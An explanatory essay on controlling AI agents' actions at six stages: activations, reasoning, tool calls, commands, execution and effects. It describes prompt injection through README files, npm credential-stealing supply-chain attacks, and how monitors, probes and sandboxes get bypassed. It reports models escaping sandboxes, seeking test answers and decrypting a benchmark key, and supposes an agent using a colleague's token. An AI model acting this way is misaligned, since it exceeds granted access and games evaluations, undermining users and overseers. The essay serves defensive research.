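# Where to control an AI agent's actions, from internal activations to real-world effects, and why one sandbox is not enough

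## How an AI agent's action reaches the world

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" rather than following a fixed script. People use agents to write and test software, manage files, search the web and submit expense claims. An agent with this access can also delete the wrong files, publish a secret or follow instructions that an attacker has planted, so the people who build and run agents put controls around them. A control can sit at any of several places between the model's internal computation and the resulting change, and its position determines what it can observe and prevent.

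### The parts of an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It works on tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software converts the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). As the network processes tokens, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. People can't read activations the way they read a sentence, but researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to score them for some property. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called reasoning text or chain of thought.

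A model by itself can only produce text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. In Codex, this cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that a single user request could involve hundreds of tool calls.

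United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes in the harness all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and produces effects outside itself. The agent's environment is the files, websites and systems it works on. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each have their own harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that updating the harness can change how an agent behaves even when the model stays the same.

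In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) write the model's output as a pair (t, **a**), a tool t with arguments **a**, and call it a proposal. The harness executes the proposal, obtains an observation o and appends o to the context, which is all the text the model reads at its next step. The paper groups a coding agent's tools by effect into those that read files, those that write files and those that execute commands. Executing commands is the broadest category, because an unrestricted command can read, write, install software and use the network.

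The context mixes material from more and less trustworthy sources. Bouras and colleagues trust the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings, but not anything that comes from the working repository (the project's folder of code) or from command output. The harness joins all of it into one text, and Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, observe that the model often has no reliable way to separate instructions from data within it. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in source code, and the agent then follows them.

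### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a developer downloads somebody else's JavaScript project and asks an agent to run the tests. The agent would usually run `npm test`, which uses npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. The essay *There Is No Universal Sandbox for Agent Security* uses the same command to set out a common five-stage scheme: internal activations, chain of thought, tool calls, commands and code, and execution together with its real-world effects. The last stage combines a process running on the developer's machine with a change in a system that may belong to somebody else. Different people often control the two, so this section treats them separately, for a total of six stages.

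The harness first sends the request to the model, along with its own instructions and a description of each available tool. The model then computes its activations, and so far nothing has changed outside the machines that run it.

Next, the model generates reasoning text. It might write that the project has a `package.json` file, so npm is the right program, and that it should run the test script. Who can read this text depends on the product. In Bolin's example, OpenAI's server sends the Codex harness a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that the server can decrypt later. A company that builds on such a service can read the summary but not the full reasoning.

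The model then writes a call to the shell tool with `npm test` as the command. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a harness may at this point check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the arguments or ask a person to approve the call. Bouras and colleagues require an interceptor that can reject a call before the harness executes it, and they consider a hook that only observes calls insufficient.

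If the call passes, the harness hands the command, here `npm test`, to the operating system. A command is a line of text that starts a program, and this one can run a lot of code. npm looks up the "test" entry in the project's `package.json` file, which might contain `node test.js`, to use npm's example. The same file can define scripts named `pretest` and `posttest`, which run before and after the test. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, npm passes each line to the system's shell (`/bin/sh` on Unix-like systems), and the scripts can be any kind of executable file. npm also adds a folder of programs from the project's dependencies (the outside packages it relies on) to the places where the shell looks for programs, so a familiar-looking name in a script can start code that a dependency supplied. The `ignore-scripts` setting switches off the before and after scripts, but npm still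 runs the test script itself. The people who wrote the project and its dependencies have therefore decided what `npm test` does on the developer's machine.

The operating system now starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory and, normally, the permissions of the user who started it. A process can start further processes with the same permissions. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, it has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ubuntu's *syscalls* manual page defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". A sandbox acts at this stage by limiting which files, networks and system functions a process can reach.

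The last stage is the command's effects. A genuine test run has few. It produces some temporary files and a report, which the harness adds to the context so that the model can choose its next action. Other commands change systems elsewhere, for example by publishing a package or altering a database. These changes usually require a credential, a secret that proves an identity to another system, such as a password, an access token or an SSH key. An SSH key is a small file that many developers use to log in to remote servers and code hosts. The remote system receives a request and a valid credential, and generally has no information about the process, model or person behind the request.

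Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to data and tools. An agent can send an email through an MCP server without running any shell command on the user's computer. As Bolin explains, the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

Researchers also divide agents in other ways. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses seven layers, including memory, coordination between agents, and governance. Xu and Chen use four: context and instructions, tools and actions, stored state, and the wider ecosystem of extensions and automation. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) starts from a loop in which the harness assembles the context, the model plans, and the harness authorizes the request, executes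 it and updates the context. These schemes are better for listing where an attack can enter or persist, for example in a poisoned memory that resurfaces weeks later. The six stages follow a single action from start to finish, so they make it easier to decide where to check it, but they leave out whatever carries over from one action to the next.

### Three cases

Three variations on the request to run the tests show how differently an action can go wrong.

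In case A, the test script secretly reads the developer's private SSH key and sends it to an outside server. The model called `npm test` because the user wanted the tests run, and nothing in its context mentioned the key. The model's activations, reasoning text and tool call are the same as they would be with a harmless test script. The theft is visible only in the code on disk and in what the running process does.

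Attacks of this kind predate agents, and a person who typed the same command would lose the same key. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), a September alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, described a self-replicating program that had compromised over 500 npm packages and sent the credentials it found to an attacker. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* lists SSH keys among the credentials that victims should replace. On May 14, 2026, attackers published three releases of the package node-ipc with hidden code that collected SSH credential files along with cloud, database and other secrets. Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored node-ipc npm releases steal developer credentials through DNS queries* (2026) notes that the code did not need an npm life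 cycle script to start, so disabling those scripts would not have stopped it.

In case B, the agent follows the setup steps in a README, the file of instructions that accompanies most software projects. One step is to upload a private file to an outside address, and the agent does it. This is prompt injection, and unlike in case A, the model itself requests the harmful action. The upload is visible in the tool call, although the model may describe it in its reasoning text as an ordinary part of the setup.

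Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, measured how often planted instructions make an agent leak private data from the user's machine. They built a test set by adding such instructions to 500 real README files. A commercially deployed agent with access to the terminal, file system and network leaked the data in up to 85% of attempts. This was the highest rate they observed on that product, not an average for agents in general. Models from four families also followed planted instructions in a simulated environment, and none of the 15 people in a user study detected them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports much lower rates from a different test of prompt injection. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The two tests used different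 agents, attacks and settings, so their percentages shouldn't be compared directly. Even the lower rates leave some risk for an agent that reads thousands of files, particularly if the attacker can keep trying.

Anthropic also describes a third party's report about Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Claude followed instructions hidden in a file in the user's folder and uploaded other files from the folder to an attacker's account. The execution stage had an egress control, a rule on which outside destinations a program may contact, but it allowed the upload.

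Case C has no attacker. Suppose the tests need a package from a company's private server that the agent's account can't access. The model searches the disk, finds an access token that belongs to a colleague of the developer, and uses it to download the package. The tests run and the user gets the result they asked for, but the agent used a credential that nobody gave it. The search for the token and its use both appear in the agent's tool calls, but the private server receives a valid token and will probably accept it.

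Case C is an example of what Anthropic calls model misbehavior, in which an agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognized a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. None of these incidents involved a borrowed token, but in each, as in case C, the model found a way around an obstacle. Anthropic expects more capable models to make fewer obvious errors but also to be better at finding unexpected routes to a goal.

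### Who can place a control

Four parties can put controls on this path. The model developer trains the model and often runs it on its own servers. The harness builder writes the software that carries out tool calls. The operator is the company or person who sets up the agent. In Chu's account, the operator decides which tools the agent may use, which servers and packages connect to it, and what the logs record. The resource owner runs the system on which the agent acts, such as a database or a code host. One organization can have several roles. For example, Anthropic is both the model developer and the harness builder for Claude Code. A programmer who runs Claude Code on a laptop is its operator.

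| Stage | What is visible | Who can place a control | Block or only warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Numbers inside the network, which a probe can score | Model developer, or an operator who runs an open model on its own machines | Mostly warn, though whoever runs the model can also halt it on a high score |
| Reasoning text | The plan as the model words it, or a summary | Model developer; harness builder, as far as the developer releases the text | Warn; block if the harness holds back the tool call until the check is complete |
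| Tool call | The tool, its arguments and the agent that made the request | Harness builder; operator, through permission settings | Block, if the check comes before execution |
| Command and code | The command line, plus any scripts and source files that the control opens | Harness builder; operator | Block, before the program starts |
| Execution | Processes, system calls, opened files and network connections | Operator; harness builder, if the product includes a sandbox | Block, by refusing access; monitoring alone only warns |
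| Effects | The incoming request, its credential and the record it would change | Resource owner | Block, before accepting the change; afterwards only record it or try to reverse it |

Broadly, the early stages reveal more about what the model is trying to do, and the later ones allow firmer limits on what happens. The stages a party can control also depend on its role. A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot place a probe on the model's activations and may receive only a summary of its reasoning, so the tool call is often the first stage that the company can inspect in full and block. Resource owners are limited to later stages. In case A, the owner of a server that accepts the stolen SSH key has nothing to inspect until somebody tries to log in with it.

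## Understanding an action versus being able to stop it

*There Is No Universal Sandbox for Agent Security* describes the trade-off between early and late stages as it is usually stated. It adds that controls near the model are easy to bypass and that controls near the operating system have little evidence of an action's purpose. In 2003, Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* had already described a version of this trade-off for software that detects break-ins. A detector on the computer itself has an excellent view of the programs there but can be attacked by an intruder, while a detector out in the network is harder to attack but has a poor view.

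The popular version of this distinction is roughly right, but it uses "intent" to mean several different things and assumes that a control is firm because it comes late on the path from internal activations to real-world effects.

### What "intent" can mean

The user's goal is what the person wants done. The model's aim is what the model is trying to do at a given step. The action's meaning is what the action amounts to, which depends on context, such as whether a file is private or a database holds live data.

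In the three cases from the previous section, the user's goal, the model's aim and the effect of the action don't always match. In case A, the user and the model both want to run the tests, but the action amounts to stealing a key. In case B, the user wants the project set up and the model aims to follow the setup steps, one of which leaks a private file. In case C, the model aims to use a colleague's token to get around a missing permission, which the user never asked it to do.

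The evidence for the user's goal, the model's aim and the action's meaning lies in different places. The request contains only part of the user's goal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) uses "intent alignment" for the problem of judging whether an action matches what the user wants, and points out that users can't list every permission an agent will need before it starts. The model's aim leaves traces in its activations and perhaps in its reasoning text. The action's meaning may depend on facts that appear in neither.

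*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) is a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they happen. It describes an agent with permission to query a customer database and send email. If the agent reads customers' personal data and then emails an outside address, the two permitted actions may together be a breach. Deleting database records, by contrast, looks dangerous until one learns that the user asked the agent to clean up test data. Errico considers the model's reasoning too opaque to verify, so AARM compares each action with the user's original request and a record of the session, without trying to establish the model's aim.

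### What makes a control firm

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to allow for a user who would write programs to take the machine over. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user's programs may do. Anderson placed three requirements on any mechanism that implements it:

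- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter is worthless.
- It must always run. If some programs skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson then applied these requirements to a commercial system, Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that restriction, even when working for a user. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because it and its supporting software totaled 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

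A control is firm if every path to the effect passes through it, which makes it non-bypassable, and the agent can't change it. Placing a control late guarantees neither property. For example, the Codex sandbox sits at the execution stage but doesn't cover MCP tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses a more serious failure, in which agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A network restriction at the execution stage failed to stop them because it covered the agents' direct connections but not those that a shared service could make for them. The paper treats this as a lapse in complete mediation, the principle that every request must go through the check, and rejects the conclusion that containment can't work.

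A firm control can still be inaccurate. A company that runs a model on its own servers could put every output through a classifier that the model cannot avoid or alter, but the classifier would still miss some bad outputs. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a language model as a reference monitor, since nobody can prove that the model will apply a policy consistently.

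Even a monitor with no gaps and no errors can't enforce every policy. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits in 2000 for mechanisms that watch a program run, step by step, and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system checks belong to this class. Write σ for one run of the program and Π for the set of all its possible runs. A policy is a yes-or-no condition on Π, and a monitor of this class can enforce it only if three things are true:

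1. The policy judges each run separately. It has the form "every σ in Π satisfies P", where P is a condition on a single run.
2. A run can't recover from a violation. If the steps so far break P, every continuation breaks P too.
3. Any run that breaks P does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they state that some bad thing never happens. A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't guarantee that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds, because halting a program doesn't stop time from passing.

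Access control meets the conditions because the bad thing is a forbidden operation, and the monitor can halt the program just before it. Information flow doesn't meet them, because whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run can't show that.

This matters for agents because "don't leak the private file" is a rule about information flow. A monitor has to enforce a stricter rule in its place, such as Schneider's example of no sending after a file read. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, moves to "file read" at the first read, and then halts the program at any attempt to send. The stricter rule also stops harmless runs, because an agent that had opened a README could no longer send anything. The rule works only if its definition of sending covers every way to send, including those Schneider describes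 as "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

### The semantic gap

A user thinks in terms of private files and trusted recipients, while the monitor in Schneider's example receives only reads and sends. The semantic gap is this difference between the terms people use to state a policy and the events that the control enforcing it can observe. The phrase comes from research on virtual machines. Jain, Baig and colleagues use it in *SoK* for the difficulty of working out what an operating system is doing from the hardware-level view of the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. They found that much of the progress in closing the gap had come from trusting the operating system inside the virtual machine again, although the monitoring was meant to avoid relying on it.

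According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, ordinary computers use layers to handle the gap between understanding an action and being able to stop it. The operating system controls which folders a browser may write to, and the browser controls which cookies each website receives. An agent turns a broad request in plain language into low-level actions, with no layer in between where a finer rule could go.

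If a control observes the same thing for a wanted action and an unwanted one, no improvement to its rule can make it reliably right about both. Let o(x) be what a control at some stage observes when action x arrives, and let the control decide from o(x) alone. Suppose a wanted action a and an unwanted action b have o(a) = o(b). A fixed rule gets the same input both times, so it either blocks both actions and is wrong about a, or allows both and is wrong about b. Random decisions don't help, because a rule that blocks this observation with probability p is wrong about a with probability p and about b with probability 1 − p, and these always add up to 1. This holds whether the rule is a simple list or a large neural network, and whether or not the control can be bypassed.

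Suppose an egress control handles 1,000 uploads to a host on its allowed list and cannot distinguish the 10 unwanted uploads from the rest. Allowing them all lets the 10 unwanted uploads through, while blocking them all stops 990 legitimate ones. Blocking half at random stops about 495 legitimate uploads and still lets about 5 unwanted ones through. Blocking everything is better than allowing everything only if an unwanted upload does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one.

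The only way to do better is to add another observation. If an earlier check flags 28 of the uploads, 8 unwanted and 20 legitimate, blocking only those 28 stops 20 legitimate uploads and lets 2 unwanted ones through. This is better than allowing everything once an unwanted upload does more than 2.5 times the harm of blocking a legitimate one. The improvement comes entirely from the flag, because the egress control is no stronger than before.

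Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *AgentSight*, a monitor based on this principle. They argue that existing tools each record one side of the gap. A log of the agent's tool calls may show only that a script ran, and it misses what happens after the agent starts a shell command. A system monitor records every file and process but can't distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing malicious code. AgentSight captures both the traffic between the agent and its model and the events in the kernel, using eBPF, a Linux technology for attaching small programs to the kernel. It links the two records by checking which process started which, whether an event closely followed a model response, and whether names or addresses in the response reappear in the system calls. A second language model reads the combined record and looks for suspicious sequences.

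The combination helps, for example, when a program reads an SSH key. A program that logs in to a code host over SSH may open the developer's private key and connect to an outside server, and so may the malicious script in case A. The kernel events can look much alike, but the request helps distinguish them, because these events look normal after a request to upload finished code but not after a request to run the tests.

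In one trial, Zheng and colleagues had an agent build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified an attack with high confidence. This single case, with no count of false alarms, shows that the method can work but not how often. AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% over three tasks, from 0.4% for compiling code to 4.9% for writing it. It only observes, so it recorded the theft without preventing it. The systems in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) and *AgentKernel* (2026) instead pass the user's intent to the kernel to block actions there.

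### Where information enters and where it is lost

A theorem called the data-processing inequality explains why early stages hold the best evidence of the model's aim. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let M be the model's aim, A its activations, T the tool call and N the network request that follows. If T depends on M only through A, and N depends on M only through T, then

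I(M; A) ≥ I(M; T) ≥ I(M; N).

Each step can preserve or lose information about M, but can't add any. Suppose a model would write exactly the same upload call for an honest reason as for a dishonest one. Then the call contains no information about which reason the model had, and neither does anything the harness or the operating system derives from it.

Reasoning text doesn't have a fixed place in this order. The model computes both its reasoning and its tool call from activations, and it can write an innocent explanation and then make a call that reveals what it is really doing. The inequality ranks the activations as a whole above both the text and the call, but doesn't rank those two against each other. It is also consistent with learning more by combining observations. A database query followed by an outside email can reveal more than either one alone.

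The inequality applies only if no relevant information enters along the way, and in case A some does. Let H be whether the test script steals the key. If the model has never opened the script or read anything about it, its activations are independent of H, so I(H; A) = 0. The evidence enters with the script, so information about the harm grows along the path. *There Is No Universal Sandbox for Agent Security* describes the same attack differently, saying that the activation and reasoning stages detect a vague intent to steal data, but not with enough certainty to block it. That can't be right for a script the model hasn't read, because the model had no such intent. If it had opened the script first, its activations might have contained some evidence of the danger.

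Other facts become available at the end of the path, where the action reaches a resource. A code host, for example, has a record of who may change which project, so rules applied there can recover some of the action's meaning.

The trade-off therefore holds for the model's aim, because evidence of that aim can only decrease after the activations. The fact that determines what an action means may enter at any stage, so the trade-off doesn't hold for the action's meaning. For example, the user's goal is in the original request, and a control at any stage can use it if somebody builds a way to pass it along.

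### Information that a control can use

Even for the model's aim, the stage with the most information isn't necessarily the easiest to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with intercepted coded messages. Mathematically, they contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper proposes a measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computing power can extract. By that measure, processing such as decryption can add information, so the data-processing inequality fails. Similarly, activations may contain everything that determines the next tool call, but a probe may extract less from them than a simple program can from the finished call, which names the tool and the file.

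Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the same distinction for reasoning text. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning text and Y the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading Z as well as X. They prove that

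0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning text adds about Y for someone who already has the prompt. If it adds none, even an ideal monitor gains nothing. But some information doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. The flag in the upload example raises the chance that an upload is unwanted from 1% to about 29%, and "wanted" is still the better guess. The flag is valuable because the two mistakes have different costs, which accuracy doesn't measure.

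Real monitors do worse than the ideal one, which Anwar and colleagues attribute to two kinds of error. The first, the information gap, occurs when the monitor misjudges what the model will do, given its reasoning. The second, elicitation error, occurs when the monitor misjudges whether the resulting output has the property in question. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have limited ability to hide a message in ordinary-looking text. If so, better monitors could extract considerably more information from the same reasoning text.

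### Comparing positions

Errico's specification rates four places where an operator could enforce rules on an agent. A gateway is a server between the agent and its tools that passes on approved calls. Instrumentation is checking code inside the agent's software. A kernel monitor uses eBPF to inspect system calls. A vendor hook is an interface that the agent's vendor provides so customers can apply their own rules. In the table, semantic visibility means how well the control can identify an action, and context means how much of the user's request and the session so far is available to it.

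| Position | What the operator must control | Bypass resistance | Semantic visibility | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Network | High | High | Limited |
| Instrumentation | Agent's code | Medium | Very high | Full |
| Kernel monitor | Host computer | Very high | Low | None |
| Vendor hook | Policy only | Depends on vendor | Depends on vendor | Depends on vendor |

These ratings are Errico's judgments of the designs, not measurements. Instrumentation and the kernel monitor fit the popular trade-off well. The gateway does well on both sides because tool calls reach it as structured requests through a single point. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover shell commands, local files or direct web requests. Its high rating for bypass resistance also assumes a network that forces all tool traffic through it.

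The ratings also suggest where to enforce each kind of rule. AARM separates actions that are always forbidden from actions whose acceptability depends on context. A kernel monitor can block an agent from opening a certain file or contacting a certain address without information about the agent's purpose. But it can't determine whether an email fits the user's request, so Errico says kernel monitoring alone doesn't satisfy the specification and recommends it as a backstop.

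*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a control may enforce its policy perfectly while the policy fails to capture what the user meant. For example, "Do not share sensitive data" doesn't specify what counts as sensitive, which changes with the task. The paper calls for software that translates such instructions into formal rules and checks that the two agree. But natural language is ambiguous, so any automated check of their agreement is probabilistic. Even a deterministic control can therefore depend on a fallible judgment about what its rule should be.

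## Controls on internal activations

The earliest place to control an agent's actions is in the model's activations, usually with a probe. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so whoever runs the model can check every request with little extra computation. Probes detect fairly reliably when a model's input contains an attack, but predicting whether the model will act on the attack is harder. Because harmful requests are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even when its error rates look low.

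### How a probe works

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the results that tools return. Their method has three steps, and anyone who wants alarms from the probe adds a fourth:

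1. Collect labelled examples. Each example is a moment when the model is about to respond. The label y is 1 if the latest tool result contains a planted instruction and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the model does next.
2. Record a hidden state for each example. This is a vector h, a list of the activations at one layer of the network for one token. Dong and colleagues take it just before the model's first output token and rescale each number to a common range.
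3. Fit a weight for each number in h, plus a constant b. The score is z = w·h + b, where w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into an estimated probability p. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which penalizes confident mistakes most.
4. Choose a threshold τ and raise an alarm whenever p > τ.

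Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and b = −1, then z = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7 and p is about 0.67. That triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Researchers usually rate a probe by its AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Dong and colleagues tested probes on eight open models, using attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all absent from training. The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979. The researchers picked each model's best layer by its score on that same test, so these figures are slightly optimistic.

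A prompt has one hidden state per token, so a probe that scores all of them has to combine the scores, which is called pooling. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 20 tokens that score 5 each, while every other token scores −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The maximum is 5, which exposes the request, but a harmless prompt with one stray token at 5 has the same maximum. Averaging over each run of 10 tokens and taking the highest average gives 5 for the harmful prompt and −0.4 for the harmless one.

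In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared pooling methods for probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
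|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention (a learned weighted average) | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest weighted average over short windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

### Other ways to read and change activations

A probe needs labelled examples of what it detects. Without them, two other methods can suggest what to look for. A lens shows which words the model would be most likely to output if it produced its output directly from a middle layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and people then work out what each feature represents.

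Researchers have also trained models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tried this on an agent that was answering a question about a yoga class. The descriptions included a savings balance that appeared nowhere in the task, so they are a poor basis for deciding what to block.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, and it can show that the model uses the information a probe has found. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a network trained on move records of Othello games. A probe could recover the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When researchers altered the activations so that the probe recovered a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the rules for that position. As a control, steering could correct what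 a model does instead of stopping it, but a mistaken correction would alter a legitimate answer.

### Exposure, recognition and commitment

A probe may detect exposure (the model has read something dangerous), recognition (its activations represent the danger), or commitment (it is about to act on what it has read), depending on the probe's labels. An agent that summarizes a suspicious email is exposed and may recognize the attack, but it does nothing wrong unless it follows the email's instructions.

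Dong and colleagues labelled examples by whether the agent had been exposed to a planted instruction, and their probes kept working even when attacks succeeded. In one test, a language model rewrote each planted instruction until the agent obeyed it, and the existing probes still scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap, because the activations contain evidence of the attack that doesn't reliably change what the model does.

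The same study has some evidence on whether models recognize attacks. It presented each model with pairs of opposing statements at the start of its reasoning and measured which one the model favored. Qwen3-8B's preference for "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond" predicted exposure to an attack with an AUROC of 0.947. A model can recognize an attack in this sense and still obey it. When Sinha asked Qwen2.5-7B to rate its own situation, its ratings identified planted instructions almost perfectly (0.969–1.000) but predicted whether it would comply only slightly better than chance (0.615).

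Sinha's main experiment separates exposure from commitment. Qwen2.5-7B worked on 280 AgentDojo office tasks, and Sinha counted a run as unsafe if the model's own next tool call used a tool that the attacker wanted. A probe trained in the common way, on unsafe runs against all others, raised these alarms before the tool call:

| Type of run | Runs | Runs with an early alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No planted instruction | 40 | 18 |
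| Planted instruction, model didn't obey | 99 | 99 |
| Planted instruction, model obeyed | 141 | 141 |

The probe raised an alarm on every unsafe run, but also on every run in which the model read the attack and ignored it. About 55% of its alarms preceded an unsafe call, hardly better than the 50% it would have achieved by raising an alarm on every run. Among runs with a planted instruction, its AUROC for distinguishing runs where the model obeyed from runs where it didn't was 0.672.

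Sinha then trained new probes only on runs with a planted instruction, so exposure to the instruction could no longer help separate the two groups. The best probe predicted the unsafe call with an AUROC of 0.853 on Qwen, and the same approach reached 0.896 on Mistral-7B and 0.912 on OLMo-2-7B. An unsafe call is therefore partly predictable before the model makes it. However, a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the visible text did as well as the probe on Qwen, scoring 0.855.

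Neither result carries over fully to new conditions. On four attack wordings absent from training, the best probe's score fell to 0.572. A simpler probe, which measures whether an activation is closer to the average safe or the average unsafe example, scored 0.756. Sinha chose the simpler probe as the most stable after seeing these results, and the test sets contain few unsafe runs.

Fomin, David and LeVi reached a more negative conclusion in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026). Sinha reports that one of their probes separated constructed examples with an AUC of 1.000 but raised no alarm in 342 prepared cases where the model then acted unsafely. Their best predictor of future behavior reached 0.801. Sinha attributes such failures to the choice of training examples and reproduced the pattern in new data, but didn't rerun the original experiments. Fomin, David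 and LeVi agree with Sinha that a high score for separating attacked from clean inputs doesn't show that a probe can predict actions.

### What a high score may measure

Even a probe for exposure may respond to something other than danger. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read screenshots, on 80 recorded web-browsing tasks, 20 of them held out for testing. Some screenshots had an added banner with a malicious instruction, and a probe distinguished these from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998.

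They then kept the probe and changed only the content of the banner. The probe also separated screenshots with scrambled text from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998. When it compared malicious banners with scrambled ones, its AUC was 0.489, about the same as guessing. The AUC was 0.718 for malicious banners against banners with a harmless instruction, and 0.990 against colored rectangles without text. Most of the original score could therefore come from the presence of a text banner. The probe may be somewhat sensitive to meaning, given the result for harmless instructions, but that result rests on only five different texts.

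Li and colleagues also planted instructions in the text of web pages and tool results. The probes reached AUCs of 0.705 and 0.771 on this test, while a classifier reached 1.000 using four numbers: the step in the task, the length of the task, the length of the prompt and the difference in length from the clean version. Planting an instruction always makes the prompt longer, so the difference in length is enough to identify the planted instructions. The classifier can't replace a probe in real use, where there is no clean version to compare with, but its result shows that a detector could pass the test without any evidence about the instruction's meaning.

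Dong and colleagues respond that small training sets encourage such shortcuts. As they enlarged theirs, the gap between performance on the training data and performance on unfamiliar attacks narrowed. Their probe for Qwen3-8B also scored 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks. This is good evidence against a shortcut specific to one data set, but the probe could still be relying on a feature that planted instructions generally share. Its scores best matched the statement that a tool output contains a directive, and harmless installation steps also contain directives.

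Several results suggest that probes will perform worse in use than their published scores imply. Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 data sets and found that ordinary cross-validation, which tests on held-out examples from the same data sets, gave AUC values 8.0–16.5 points higher than tests on a data set the probe had never seen. In David, Fomin and LeVi's *Latent Undertow*, about three common typos per message reduced a probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate. Pooling over several positions helped most when the typos were concentrated in one place.

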